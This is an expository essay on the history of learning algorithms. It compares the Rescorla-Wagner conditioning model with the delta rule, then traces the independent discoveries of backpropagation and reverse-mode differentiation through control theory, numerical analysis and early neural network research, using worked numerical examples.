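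Gluck and Bower tested the delta rule on people. Nineteen students each diagnosed 250 imaginary patients with one of two invented diseases, and learned after each diagnosis whether it was right. One disease was three times as common as the other. One symptom, say a bloody nose, appeared in 60% of patients with the rare disease and 20% of patients with the common one, so a patient with that symptom was equally likely to have either. Models in which people remember past cases or count frequencies predict an answer of 50%. The delta rule predicts that people will favor the rare disease, because a symptom gains less weight when other symptoms already predict the disease. The other symptoms were better signs of the common disease, so the bloody nose ends with a weight of about 0.45 toward the rare disease and only 0.02 toward the common one. The students did judge the rare disease more likely.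 This is evidence against exact matching of frequencies, but it doesn't single out the delta rule, because someone who ignored how common the diseases were would also favor the rare one, with an answer of 75%.

Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995) reviewed the model's successes and failures in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* and traced the failures to the model's assumptions. In one case, an animal has again learned about two cues separately, and a third, new cue is then added. The combined prediction of 2 is too high, so all three associations fall together, and the new cue ends at about −0.33. According to the model, then, the animal should learn that the new cue signals safety, even though a shock has followed it on every trial. Dawson notes that there is little evidence that animals do this. The prediction comes from the same arithmetic as overexpectation, so it is hard to discard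 one and keep the other.

The model also fails to capture several lasting effects of experience. If an experimenter repeatedly presents a tone with no outcome, the prediction is 0 and the outcome is 0, so there is no error and nothing should change. Yet animals that have had this experience are slower to learn about the tone later, an effect called latent inhibition. In the model, an association that has risen to 1 and then fallen to 0 is identical to one that never formed, but animals often relearn faster than they first learned. And if a cue has come to signal safety, with an association of −1, presenting it alone with no shock should bring the association back to 0, because the outcome of 0 exceeds the prediction by 1. In animals, such cues tend to keep their meaning. These failures suggest that a model needs to store more than one number per cue.

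Another failure also occurs in the engineers' machines. Suppose food follows the light alone and the tone alone, but not the two together. The best weighted sum gives each cue a weight of 1/3, so it predicts more food for the combination (2/3) than for either cue alone, when it should predict less. Animals can learn this problem, but a single ADALINE cannot, for the same reason that a single unit could not represent hot weekends at the kiosk. Both fields found the same solution. Psychologists proposed that animals treat a combination as an extra cue, and in the 1960s engineers at Stanford added products of the inputs as extra inputs.

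The equation also leaves out timing within a trial. It updates once per trial, so it treats a tone that comes half a second before the shock the same as one that comes half a minute before, although the interval strongly affects how well a rat learns. In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, Sutton and Barto (1987) describe a flaw in their first attempt to fix this. In that model, a cue gained strength when the unit's output rose and lost strength when it fell. When a short shock ended at the same moment as the cue, as in many standard experiments, the rise and fall cancelled, and the model predicted that the animal would never learn to expect the shock. Their replacement used temporal-difference learning, whose update reduces to the delta rule if the term for future predictions is zero.

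Even blocking has come into doubt. In 2016 Maes and colleagues reported that they had failed to find it in 15 experiments on rats and mice, although their procedures were close or identical to those of published studies. They suspected that journals had been publishing only the successes. Fabian Soto replied in 2018 that newer theories of association predict little or no blocking when the two cues resemble each other. Maes and colleagues answered that the failures were still surprising.

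Even the original equation gives Soto's point some support. Suppose two similar sounds each have one feature of their own and one that they share. With the same rate and number of trials as before, the second sound ends at about 0.50 after pretraining with the first and at about 0.67 without it. That gap is much harder to detect than the one between 0.054 and 0.5. But experimenters can also use similarity to excuse any failure unless they measure it beforehand. So the 15 failures do not refute the equation, but they make blocking a poorer foundation than textbooks suggest.

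Despite this, the model spread. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, found applications in verbal learning, social psychology, colour aftereffects and the regulation of the body, among other areas. Miller and colleagues objected that researchers had begun to judge neural network models by whether they were equivalent to the Rescorla-Wagner model. Researchers often achieved this equivalence by building in the delta rule, in which case the agreement adds no new evidence about animals.

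### Equivalent rules, different behaviour

Dawson ran simulated perceptrons through standard conditioning experiments, and several results differed from those of the Rescorla-Wagner model. The simulations tested the common textbook claim that the two are formally equivalent.

Dawson's main network passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped function, which keeps its output between 0 and 1, and learns from the error in that output. Suppose it has learned to switch on for the light alone and for the tone alone. When both appear, the sum is larger, but the output can only get slightly closer to 1, the correct value. This leaves almost no error to learn from, so overexpectation does not occur. Dawson then replaced the S-shaped function with a bell-shaped one, which responds to middling sums but not to large ones. The sum for light and tone together was now too large, and the unit switched off.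 Correcting this error left its response to each cue alone below 0.5, so overexpectation reappeared. Both networks learned by the delta rule, adapted to each function.

The S-shaped network also produced latent inhibition, which the Rescorla-Wagner model cannot do. Networks that had first seen a cue without any outcome took an average of 428.4 passes through the training examples to learn about it, compared with 421.0 for networks that had not. The difference was statistically very reliable, but it is less than 2%, and its cause seems to have little to do with animals. An S-shaped unit whose weights are all near zero gives an output of one half, so during exposure to the cue alone it has to learn to stay off. This pushes the cue's weight below zero, which later training must reverse.

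Dawson argues that equivalent systems can disagree because they solve the same problem by different procedures. A network has to produce a response before it can learn, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner equation changes associations directly and leaves responding out. This is true, but the equivalence is also exact only for linear units, whose output is the sum of the associations. To extend the proof to S-shaped units, Dawson redefines the total association as λ times the unit's output. The equations then have the same form, but the error is no longer calculated from the sum that Rescorla and Wagner used, which is what produces overexpectation.

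A linear unit trained with the delta rule does show overexpectation, and so would an ADALINE, since Widrow and Hoff measured the error before the switch. The disagreement Dawson found is therefore between the Rescorla-Wagner model and later kinds of perceptron, and the model still matches the 1960 rule. The disagreement also shows that a small change can break such a match, which is a reason for caution when counting two similar formulas as one discovery.

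### Convergence or the simplest formula

One rule came from fitting the behaviour of animals and the other from solving sets of linear equations. In 1981 Sutton and Barto suggested that both might describe "some ingredient essential for adaptive behavior" (quoted in Dawson), which would mean that engineers had found a rule that nature uses. By 1987 they thought the match should not be surprising, because animals and engineers face similar demands.

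The match could instead reflect a shared preference for simple formulas. Suppose someone wants a formula in which the prediction is a sum over the inputs present, learning is proportional to the error, and the weights of absent inputs do not change. Those requirements determine almost everything except the learning rate, so engineers and psychologists would arrive at the same formula whether or not any animal used it. Selection also makes the match look more impressive. Psychologists proposed several other theories of conditioning in the following decade, including ones in which animals change how much they attend to a cue, but nobody remarks on the theories that did not resemble an engineering rule.

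But the sum was not an obvious choice for psychologists, who had worked for years with formulas in which each cue had its own limit, until Kamin's data changed that. The sum then predicted overexpectation, which simplicity alone gave no reason to expect in animals. So the evidence supports the part of the bolder reading that says rats and pigeons, in many simple experiments, behave as if they add up their predictions and learn from the difference between the total and the outcome. It doesn't support the claim that their brains apply this equation. The equation's failure to account for latent inhibition, relearning and timing shows that other processes are also involved, and a quite different mechanism could produce the same sums in simple cases.

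If, as the deflationary explanation holds, a few natural requirements nearly determine the delta rule, that is itself a reason to call the rule easy to design. Rosenblatt and Widrow's group reached versions of it within a year of each other. Rescorla and Wagner reached theirs within about four years of Kamin's first report, while trying to explain learning in rats rather than to build anything. None of them needed optimal control. They all used the much older and simpler idea of correcting a guess in proportion to its error. This evidence indicates that the step from that idea to the delta rule was short, even if the discoveries were not fully independent.

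That step is harder in networks with hidden units, because hidden units have no target value like d or λ from which the delta rule could compute an error. Widrow and his students tried to train networks with more than one adjustable layer, failed, and turned to signal processing.

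## How backpropagation works and who found it outside neural networks

Nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit's output should be, so backpropagation calculates how a small change in that output would affect the final error. It does this for every hidden unit in one sweep, and the results give the gradient for every weight. By 1987, people working in missile design, electronics, chemical engineering, numerical analysis and computer science had arrived at this calculation. None of them was trying to train a neural network at the time, and some had only part of what a network needs in order to learn.

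### A network with one hidden unit

The smallest network that needs backpropagation has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies the input x by a weight w₁ and passes the product through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to produce a value h. The output unit multiplies h by a second weight w₂ and outputs the product.

Suppose that x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, and that the correct output is 1. Rounded to three decimals, the network computes

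h = σ(0.5 × 1) = 0.622

y = 2 × h = 1.245

The output is 0.245 too high. The loss, the number that training should reduce, is half the square of this, or 0.030.

The delta rule already gives the gradient for w₂, because the output unit has a target. A small increase in w₂ raises y by h = 0.622 times as much, and a small increase in y raises the loss by 0.245 times as much, so the gradient is 0.245 × 0.622 = 0.152.

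The effect of w₁ passes through more links before it reaches the loss. Working backward from the output:

1. The loss changes by 0.245 per unit of change in y.
2. The output y changes by w₂ = 2 per unit of change in h, so the loss changes by 0.245 × 2 = 0.490 per unit of change in h.
3. The slope of the sigmoid at this point is h(1 − h) = 0.235, so the loss changes by 0.490 × 0.235 = 0.115 per unit of change in the hidden unit's weighted sum.
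4. The weighted sum changes by x = 1 per unit of change in w₁, so the gradient for w₁ is 0.115.

Widrow and his students had no way to calculate the 0.490. It takes the place of a target, because it shows that lowering h would reduce the loss, and at what rate.

Both gradients are positive, so both weights should decrease. Subtracting half of each gradient changes w₁ to 0.442 and w₂ to 1.924. The output becomes 1.171, and the error shrinks from 0.245 to 0.171.

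### The backward rule in general

In a larger network, a hidden unit usually feeds several others, and its effects on the loss through each of them add up. Suppose the hidden unit above also feeds a second output through a weight of −1, and that this output is 0.3 too low. Raising h would lower the second output further, which adds (−1) × (−0.3) = 0.3 to the rate at which the loss rises with h. That rate becomes 0.790 instead of 0.490, and the gradient for w₁ becomes 0.186.

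To write this as a formula, let δⱼ be the change in the loss per unit of change in the weighted sum of unit j. For a linear output unit, δ is the output minus the target. For a hidden unit,

δⱼ = σ′(zⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

Here zⱼ is unit j's weighted sum, σ′(zⱼ) is the slope of its output function at zⱼ, and wₖⱼ is the weight on the connection from j to k. The sum over k includes every unit that j feeds. The gradient for a weight into unit j is δⱼ times the input on that connection. A learning step changes the weight by −η × δⱼ × input. This is the delta rule, with the calculated δⱼ replacing the error that someone had to supply.

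The same idea works for any calculation that one can break into simple operations, with or without a network. Griewank writes it as a rule for the intermediate values uⱼ of a program. Each has an "adjoint" ūⱼ, the rate at which the final result changes with it, and

ūⱼ = Σᵢ ūᵢ × ∂uᵢ/∂uⱼ

where the sum runs over the values uᵢ that the program computes directly from uⱼ. The adjoint of the final result is 1, and the others follow in reverse order, since one cannot calculate ūⱼ before the adjoints of everything that depends on uⱼ.

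This order avoids a lot of repeated calculation. Take a network with one input, ten hidden layers of ten units each, and one output, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. A change in the input can reach the output by ten billion routes. Multiplying the rates along each route and adding up the products would give the right answer, but would take too long in a larger network. The backward rule handles each of the 920 connections only once, because by the time it reaches a unit, it has already combined all the routes from there to the output into a single number.

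### Why one pass is enough

The brute-force alternative, changing one weight at a time, is inaccurate as well as slow. Raising w₁ from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the loss from 0.02999 to 0.03115, which gives a gradient of 0.116 instead of the exact 0.115. Making the change smaller reduces this error at first. But as Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues explain in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (2015), the method subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so rounding errors dominate the result when the change is very small.

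Cost is the greater obstacle. At one second per run, estimating the gradient once for a million weights would take more than eleven days.

Forward mode avoids the inaccuracy but still requires a lot of computation. A program starts from one chosen input and calculates exact rates of change alongside the ordinary values. It uses the same chain rule, the rule of calculus for multiplying the effects of successive links, but each pass gives the effect of only one weight. Starting from the loss takes much less computation because there is only one loss.

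The bound that Griewank gives is

cost of the gradient ≤ ω × cost of the function

where ω is a constant that does not depend on the number of inputs. Each operation in the forward calculation requires a fixed amount of work on the way back. If a program multiplies a by b, for example, the backward pass needs two multiplications, one to find the adjoint of a and one to find that of b. Counting multiplications alone, for calculations made up of additions, subtractions and multiplications, gives a value for ω of exactly 3. For more general programs, Baydin and colleagues give an upper limit of 6 and typical values of 2 to 3. On these figures, the gradient that took eleven days would take a few seconds.

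They also timed the methods on a formula for the energy of a fluid mixture. With 8 variables, changing the inputs one at a time took 6.9 times as long as computing the formula itself, forward mode took 2.7 times as long, and reverse mode 2.2 times. With 50 variables, the first two ratios rose to 28.6 and 7.7, while the ratio for reverse mode fell slightly to 2.0.

The saving depends on having few final results. If a program has m results and someone wants the derivative of each with respect to every input, the bound rises to m times ω. No method can avoid this in general. Griewank gives a function of n inputs and m outputs that takes about n + m multiplications to compute but n × m to differentiate in full. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it takes about 2,000 multiplications to compute and a million to differentiate. Training a network avoids the problem because it only requires the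 derivatives of one result, the network's performance score.

The backward pass also needs memory. In the small example, h appears both in the gradient for w₂ and in the slope of the sigmoid, so the program has to keep it after computing the output. The simplest procedure stores something for every operation. A program can save memory by storing only some values, called checkpoints, and recomputing the rest. For a calculation in 100 equal stages, it could keep every tenth result and then, on the way back, rebuild ten stages at a time. It would hold about 20 results at once instead of 100, and the recomputation would take roughly as long as one extra forward run. Griewank notes that with a more elaborate schedule, the memory and time required, measured as multiples of what the function alone needs, both grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

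### What a discoverer needed

Someone who wanted to train hidden units by this method had to bring together four things:

1. Smooth units, whose output changes gradually with their input.
2. The chain rule.
3. The backward order, which starts from the loss and reuses each intermediate result.
4. The decision to use the gradient for learning, by repeatedly adjusting the parts of a system so that it does better on examples.

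If the hidden unit above were a switch that turned on for any sum greater than 0, raising w₁ from 0.50 to 0.51 would not change h. The slope would be 0, and so would the gradient for w₁. Most early neural network researchers used such switches, while people who worked on rockets or circuits had equations that were already smooth.

Leibniz had the chain rule by 1676, but applying it backward is less obvious. Baydin and colleagues cite Griewank and Andrea Walther's suggestion that reverse mode looks mysterious partly because people learn the chain rule as a forward procedure. The optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, whom Griewank quotes, complained in 1982 of "a common misconception" that computing a function of n variables together with its gradient takes about n + 1 times as much computation as the function alone. Wolfe put the usual ratio at 1.5.

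Two decades after engineers had begun using the backward calculation, many people who knew calculus and worked with gradients still did not expect them to take so little computation. This makes it hard to see the backward order as an obvious consequence of calculus. But Wolfe wrote that the saving required only care with the quantities that a function and its derivatives share, and he did not present it as a deep result.

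### Flight paths and the adjoint method

The earliest of these discoveries came from aerospace engineering. An aircraft's designers may want to know how it should fly to reach a given altitude in the least time. The answer is a schedule of control settings, one for each moment of the climb, but the designers judge that schedule by a single number at the end, the total time. Arthur Bryson, who worked on missiles at Hughes and later advised Raytheon while teaching at Harvard, encountered several such problems in the 1950s. His colleague Walter Denham worked out the fastest climb for an interceptor in 1961.

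The adjoint method works backward in time to calculate how much each setting affects the result. For example, suppose a sled keeps 90% of its speed from one second to the next and also gains whatever speed its engine adds, and an engineer wants to know how each second's push affects its speed after three seconds. An extra metre per second at three seconds adds 1 metre per second to the final speed. At two seconds it adds only 0.9, because friction removes a tenth, and at one second it adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The speed gained from the engine's push during the first second is therefore multiplied by 0.81, and the gains from the second and third pushes are multiplied by 0.9 and 1. A single backward pass gives the effect of every push. In a real aircraft, the losses depend on speed and altitude, so the engineer has to simulate the flight forward before working backward.

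In symbols, let the state xₜ₊₁ of the aircraft at the next moment be a function f of its present state xₜ and the control setting uₜ. If λₜ is the effect on the final result of a small change in the state at time t, then

λₜ = λₜ₊₁ × ∂f/∂xₜ

effect of uₜ = λₜ₊₁ × ∂f/∂uₜ

These equations become those of backpropagation if the layers of a network replace moments in time and the weights replace control settings.

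The aerospace engineer Henry Kelley published gradient formulas of this kind in 1960, and Bryson's group followed in 1961 and 1962. Both used the formulas much as one trains a network. They simulated a flight, calculated the effect of every control setting, moved all the settings a little in the direction that helped, and repeated the process. In 1962 the mathematician Stuart Dreyfus derived the formulas from the chain rule alone, without the calculus of variations, the older theory of finding the best curve or path.

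Dreyfus (1990) argues in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* that the match is exact. A network has to do well on many examples with one set of weights, whereas a flight has only one path. Dreyfus therefore places all the training examples side by side in one large network with a separate output for each, which turns training into a standard optimal control problem. He concludes that neural network researchers had rediscovered the Kelley-Bryson formulas, usually by the derivation he had published in 1962. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but readers can check the algebra.

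If anything, the control version is more general. Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio (2000) derive backpropagation as a simplified form of the Kelley-Bryson formula. In a control problem, the quantity to be minimized can depend on what happens along the way, such as how much fuel an aircraft burns, as well as on the final state. The counterpart in a network is a target for a hidden unit, and they trained a network with targets for some of its hidden units on a small industrial problem. In *Stagewise Newton, differential dynamic programming, and neighboring optimum control for neural-network learning*, Mizutani and Dreyfus use other methods from control theory to train layered networks faster by taking account of how the gradient itself changes.

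So Kelley and Bryson had smooth equations, derivatives and the backward order, and they used the gradient to improve a system with many adjustable parts. But their calculations produced a schedule for one flight, whereas a controller computes an action for whatever situation it meets, including those its designer left out. According to AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Dreyfus used such gradients in 1973 to change the weights of controllers. If so, Dreyfus had combined all four ingredients in control theory before neural network researchers widely adopted the method.

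According to Bryson, his group and Kelley developed their algorithms independently at about the same time. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, traces the framework of this early work to the calculus of variations and Leonhard Euler's equations of 1744. In Moscow, Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues had also reached the backward equation by about 1960, in a theorem about the conditions that the best possible path must satisfy. Kelley and Bryson used the same kind of equation to improve paths that were not yet the best. The three groups reached their results within a few years of one another, using the same older mathematics, after digital computers had made such problems practical to solve.

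Afterwards the method spread among engineers. In 1963 Bryson and his colleague Yu-Chi Ho taught a two-week course at Harvard to 100 people, most of them from industry, and in 1969 they published a textbook. Anyone in an engineering department who later found the backward calculation could have heard of it secondhand.

### Circuits and chemical plants

A circuit designer faces a problem much like the aircraft designer's. The circuit has many components with adjustable values, and the designer wants its voltages over time to match a desired pattern as closely as possible. Griewank credits Gary Hachtel, Robert Brayton and Fred Gustavson with calculating the gradients for such problems in reverse mode. He places this work in the 1960s, but the paper he cites, on a way of setting up circuit equations, dates from 1971.

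Whichever date is right, their case is weak evidence of a separate discovery, because they took the central idea from existing mathematics. Griewank says that they started from the "costate equation", another name for the backward equation of optimal control, and converted it into steps that a computer could carry out. They had smooth equations and the backward order, and they wanted gradients to improve a design. Griewank values their work because it may be the first in which the connection between differential equations that run backward and programs that run backward is visible. Schmidhuber's list of early work also includes a 1969 paper on circuits by Stephen Director and Ronald Rohrer, so the circuit designers' interest did begin in that decade.

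Griewank writes that Ostrovskii discovered reverse mode while modelling chemical processes, some five years before Linnainmaa's work of 1970. That would be around 1965, but the paper he cites, by Ostrovskii and two colleagues, appeared in 1971. Both dates could be right if the chemical engineers used the method for years before describing it in print. Without an earlier document to support Griewank's secondhand report, the documented date is 1971.

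The later date would put Ostrovskii in print after Linnainmaa, but copying is unlikely, since Linnainmaa's work was then a master's thesis in Finnish. A debt to control theory is easier to imagine, because in many chemical plants each vessel feeds the next, so a model of the plant has the same chain of stages as a model of a flight. Griewank neither mentions such a debt nor gives evidence against one. He reports that Ostrovskii and his colleagues suggested saving memory by recomputing intermediate values. People tend to think about memory after running a method on large problems, so the chemical engineers had probably used the method as well as derived it. They had no apparent interest in applying it to learning.

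### Rounding errors

In his master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, Seppo Linnainmaa wanted to estimate how far rounding errors could throw off the final result of a computation, rather than to improve a system. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so nearly every operation introduces a small error, which later operations may magnify or shrink.

This requires knowing how strongly the result depends on each intermediate value. In the small network above, the derivative of the loss with respect to h is 0.490. If a computer stored h as 0.622 instead of 0.62246, the loss would come out about 0.00046 × 0.490 = 0.0002 too low. Linnainmaa's estimate is the sum of such contributions from every step of a calculation, and he computed all the factors in one backward sweep. Someone training the network would use the same factor of 0.490 to correct w₁ that a numerical analyst uses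 to estimate the effect of rounding h.

Linnainmaa's thesis applied the chain rule backward through a sequence of differentiable operations and included working FORTRAN code. He did not use the result for learning, or even promote it as an efficient way to calculate gradients. Some of the work appeared in English in 1976. Griewank says it attracted little attention until he telephoned Linnainmaa from the United States in the late 1980s.

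Of these cases, Linnainmaa's has the best claim to be independent of control theory. His purpose differed from that of the control engineers, and he worked with single arithmetic operations rather than moments of a flight. He told Griewank that the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park in 1970, though this is a recollection from four decades later. Helsinki's researchers had to use a computing centre in Copenhagen for heavy jobs because their own computer was small. Linnainmaa may still have had some contact with control theory. He had joined the university's first computer science class in 1967, and because there were few courses, he studied a good deal of mathematics, including optimisation, which he said did not particularly interest him.

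The difference in approach affects how much computation is needed. Suppose each stage of a calculation has 1,000 quantities, and each depends on only three from the stage before. A complete table of the dependencies has a million entries, nearly all of them zero. A method that follows individual operations handles only the 3,000 that are not zero. For this reason Schmidhuber credits Kelley and Bryson with the continuous form of backpropagation and Linnainmaa with the efficient modern version for networks with few connections. The approach matters little in a network where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, because the table has no zeros to skip.

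### Compilers, complexity and a challenge

Bernt Speelpenning reached the method through compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. At the University of Illinois, Bill Gear asked him to produce efficient derivative code automatically. Gear wanted it for "stiff" differential equations, which combine very fast changes with slow ones. Computers solve these equations with the help of a large table of derivatives. A good compiler avoids calculating the same thing twice, and Speelpenning arrived at the backward order while trying to make the derivative code efficient. His 1980 doctoral thesis went beyond Linnainmaa's by automating the method. Baydin and colleagues call his the first truly automatic implementation, because it accepted a program in a general-purpose language and generated the derivative code from it.

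Walter Baur and Volker Strassen took a more theoretical approach in 1983, asking how many arithmetic operations it takes to compute all the derivatives of a function. For rational functions, which can be computed by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, they showed that computing the whole gradient takes only a small multiple of the operations needed for the function itself. A proof that a gradient requires many operations therefore shows that the function does too. Griewank says many computer scientists know reverse mode as the Baur-Strassen method. In 1984 a group that included Yurii Nesterov extended the result to calculations built from any library of suitable elementary functions.

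Neither Speelpenning nor Baur and Strassen used gradients for learning. Griewank reports no link between their work and control theory, or between the two projects. However, Linnainmaa's paper had been available in English for several years when they did this work.

In the summer of 1987, soon after Griewank arrived at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, his colleague Jorge Moré challenged him to find a function whose gradient necessarily took much more computation than the function itself. While looking for one, Griewank found reverse mode. He wanted to understand how much computation optimisation requires, and had no network to train. Moré's challenge was a valuable hint, because asking for a counterexample suggests that there may not be one, which many of Wolfe's readers would not have guessed. Griewank may therefore have worked out the calculation himself, although it was Moré who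 suspected that it existed.

### How separate the arrivals were

The table shows which ingredients each discoverer had and what each is known to have taken from earlier work. "None reported" means only that no link appears in Griewank's history or the other accounts.

| Discoverers | Problem | Ingredients | Known link to earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley (1960), Bryson's group (1961–62) | Finding the best flight path | Smoothness, derivatives and backward order; small steps to improve a path, but no learning from examples | Shared calculus of variations; separate from each other by Bryson's account |
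| Dreyfus (1962) | Optimal control | The same, using the chain rule alone; adjusted controllers' weights in 1973 | A new derivation of the Kelley-Bryson formulas |
| Ostrovskii and colleagues (perhaps 1965, published 1971) | Modelling chemical processes | All but learning | None reported |
| Hachtel and colleagues (perhaps 1960s, published 1971) | Improving electronic circuits | All but learning from examples | The costate equation of optimal control |
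| Linnainmaa (1970, in English 1976) | Estimating rounding errors | All but learning | None reported; had studied some optimisation |
| Speelpenning (1980) | Generating derivative code | All but learning | None reported |
| Baur and Strassen (1983) | Counting the operations a gradient needs | All but learning | None reported |
| Griewank (1987) | Finding a function with an expensive gradient | All but learning | Moré's challenge |

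The common-source view implied that the formulas should match more closely than the purposes, and that later readers should often be the first to notice the match. Both are true here. Linnainmaa did not describe his rounding factors as gradients, and Dreyfus published his comparison with neural networks about thirty years after Kelley's formulas. The fields also used different terms, with control engineers speaking of adjoints or costates and analysts of rounding error speaking of impact factors.

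The common-source view also implied that most discoveries should lead back to a few teachers, papers or methods. That fits the first decade better than the second. Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus and Hachtel's group all worked with the mathematics of optimal control, and Ostrovskii may have. As far as is known, Linnainmaa, Speelpenning, and Baur and Strassen did not reach the method that way. These later discoverers shared a familiarity with computer programs, which break a calculation into a list of simple operations. Someone who has such a list and wants to know how its last line depends on all the earlier ones might naturally try reading it from the bottom up. Every programmer of the time could look at calculations this way, so the shared source was closer to a prerequisite than to a nearly finished answer.

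The strength of these later cases as evidence of independent discovery depends on how carefully anyone has looked for links between the discoverers. Griewank calls his own account "selective name-dropping" and relies partly on what the discoverers told him. He records where people said their ideas came from, but does not examine what they had read, which lectures they had attended or whom they had talked to.

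There is some evidence that researchers in fields with the same mathematics can miss each other's work. Baydin and colleagues wrote that researchers in machine learning and automatic differentiation had until very recently been largely unaware of each other, and had sometimes discovered each other's results independently. If that could happen despite decades of overlapping work and electronic search, it could easily have happened to a student in Helsinki in 1970.

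Historians can easily overcount the discoverers of backpropagation by including work on broader ideas. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls automatic differentiation "perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature", but automatic differentiation includes forward mode, which alone would require too much computation to make training practical. Schmidhuber's *Who invented backpropagation?* lists nine works from the 1960s, three of them by Bryson, alone or with a colleague. Schmidhuber cites all nine as discussions of gradient descent in systems with several stages, a broader category than discoveries of the backward pass.

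The two accounts also imply different starting dates. *Differentiable Visual Computing* says that reverse mode was "floating around" in the 1960s and probably first took definite form in 1970, with the work on rounding errors. Counting the adjoint equations as the same discovery moves the date to 1960 or earlier. It also changes the number of independent discoveries, because the stricter definition treats Kelley and Bryson as forerunners who contributed only part of the method.

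Outside neural networks, weather forecasters and oceanographers may have come closest to training. A forecast model has to start from the present state of the atmosphere, which nobody can measure everywhere. Forecasters therefore adjust the starting values to minimize a weighted sum of squared differences between the simulated weather and recent observations. They use the gradient of this sum to decide how to change each value. Griewank counts this among the earliest uses of reverse mode. For years, researchers wrote the backward programs by hand, which took great effort.

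These researchers followed a gradient, calculated backward, to fit very large numbers of adjustable values that described the atmosphere on a particular day. Training a neural network uses the same procedure, but the fitted values are then used on new examples. The people who most wanted machines to learn this way worked on neural networks, and for a long time most of them used threshold units, whose outputs have no slope to follow.

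## The discoveries within neural network research

Between 1967 and 1985, five people found a way to train hidden units by following a gradient, or something close to it: Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, Paul Werbos at Harvard, David Rumelhart in San Diego, David Parker at Stanford and Yann Le Cun in Paris. All five set out to make machines learn, so their work differs in the other three ingredients: smooth units, the chain rule and the backward order. They also differ in how much they could have learned from control theory or from one another.

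### Amari's classifiers

In 1967 Amari was working on pattern classification, in which a machine receives examples one at a time and learns to sort them into classes. He used stochastic gradient descent, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro had proposed in 1951. Like the delta rule, it takes a small step after each example instead of first adding up the gradients of all the examples. Amari proposed training many-layered networks this way, adjusting all the layers together.

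*Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022, revised December 2025) describes a test that Amari carried out with his student Saito. Their five-layer network, which had two modifiable layers, learned to separate classes that no single unit can separate. The outputs of Amari's hidden units varied continuously, so gradient descent could be used to train them.

It is less clear that Amari had the backward order. Amari (1993), in *Backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent method*, calls backpropagation a type of the stochastic descent known in the 1960s, but someone can use stochastic descent without knowing an efficient way to compute the gradient. Schmidhuber, who thinks Amari deserves far more credit than he gets, treats stochastic descent and backpropagation as separate achievements and calls backpropagation generally more efficient than Amari's method.

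Working backward saves only a modest amount of computation in a small network. In a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, applying the chain rule separately to each of the 100 weights into the hidden units means adding up ten effects per weight, one for each output. This takes about 1,000 multiplications. Working backward takes about 200, because it adds up the ten effects once for each hidden unit and reuses the total for all ten of that unit's incoming weights. A researcher with two trainable layers could manage without this method, but with ten layers the repeated work would be impractical.

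As far as is known, Amari started from statistics, and nobody seems to have reported a link between his work and the flight-path calculations of Kelley and Bryson. Schmidhuber mentions earlier work on gradient-based learning by Iakov Tsypkin, so Amari was not the only person considering such methods at the time.

### Werbos and Freud's psychic energy

Most of what is known about how Werbos arrived at backpropagation comes from an interview he gave in 1993, about two decades after the events. As a student he was interested in Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together. He realised that such a rule measures correlations, and that correlations mislead when several causes overlap. For example, sunglasses and ice cream both sell well on hot days, so a Hebbian network would use sunglasses sales to forecast ice-cream sales even if temperature were already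 one of its inputs. Werbos wanted a similar rule that didn't have this problem.

Paul Werbos found the idea for his learning algorithm in the work of Sigmund Freud. As Werbos summarised Freud's theory, if A causes B, an association forms from A to B. If B later acquires an emotional charge, energy flows backward and charges A in proportion to B's charge and the strength of the association. The National Space Society's *Paul Werbos Biography* says that he translated this "psychic energy" into the algorithm that others later called backpropagation.

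The translation is quite literal. In the small network used earlier to explain backpropagation, the output was 0.245 too high and the hidden unit fed it through a weight of 2. If the charge on the output is 0.245 and the association has a strength of 2, the charge that flows back to the hidden unit is 0.490, the same number that backpropagation uses in place of the hidden unit's missing target. Freud's version lacks only the slope of the hidden unit's output function, which is needed to carry the calculation further back. According to Werbos, the basic ideas were already in an article he published in 1968, which also criticised the standard model of a neuron that is either on or off.

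At Harvard, probably in early 1971, Werbos offered the method as a project for a computing course after three months of work on quantum physics had come to nothing. His committee included Yu-Chi Ho, who with Bryson had written the 1969 control textbook that contains the backward calculation. According to Werbos, Ho doubted that the idea would work and told him to prove some theorems first and take an "incomplete" for the course. Werbos later found this amusing, because people had begun to credit Bryson and Ho with inventing backpropagation.

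Werbos then presented the method as part of a complete model of intelligence, in which one network learned to judge situations and sent derivatives back through the others. The committee called this unacceptable and sent him to find a patron. Stephen Grossberg, who modelled biological networks, told him that the work was either wrong or already done. Marvin Minsky would not support neurons with smooth outputs, and the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin objected to talk of purpose in the brain. So Werbos reduced the proposal to a layered network and the backward calculation, and replaced the S-shaped function with one made of straight segments. The committee agreed that this would work, but considered it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate.

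If Werbos remembered that verdict correctly, these experts doubted the method when it was presented as part of a theory of the mind, but found it obvious when someone wrote it out plainly. Their reactions don't show how hard it was to think of.

### Forecasting nationalism

The political scientist Karl Deutsch saved Werbos's thesis. He had a theory of nationalism and social communication, and by his own count had "used up" ten graduate students trying to fit it to real data. Werbos used a standard statistical model in which each year's forecast depends partly on the error in the last one, but the usual procedure for fitting such a model was too slow.

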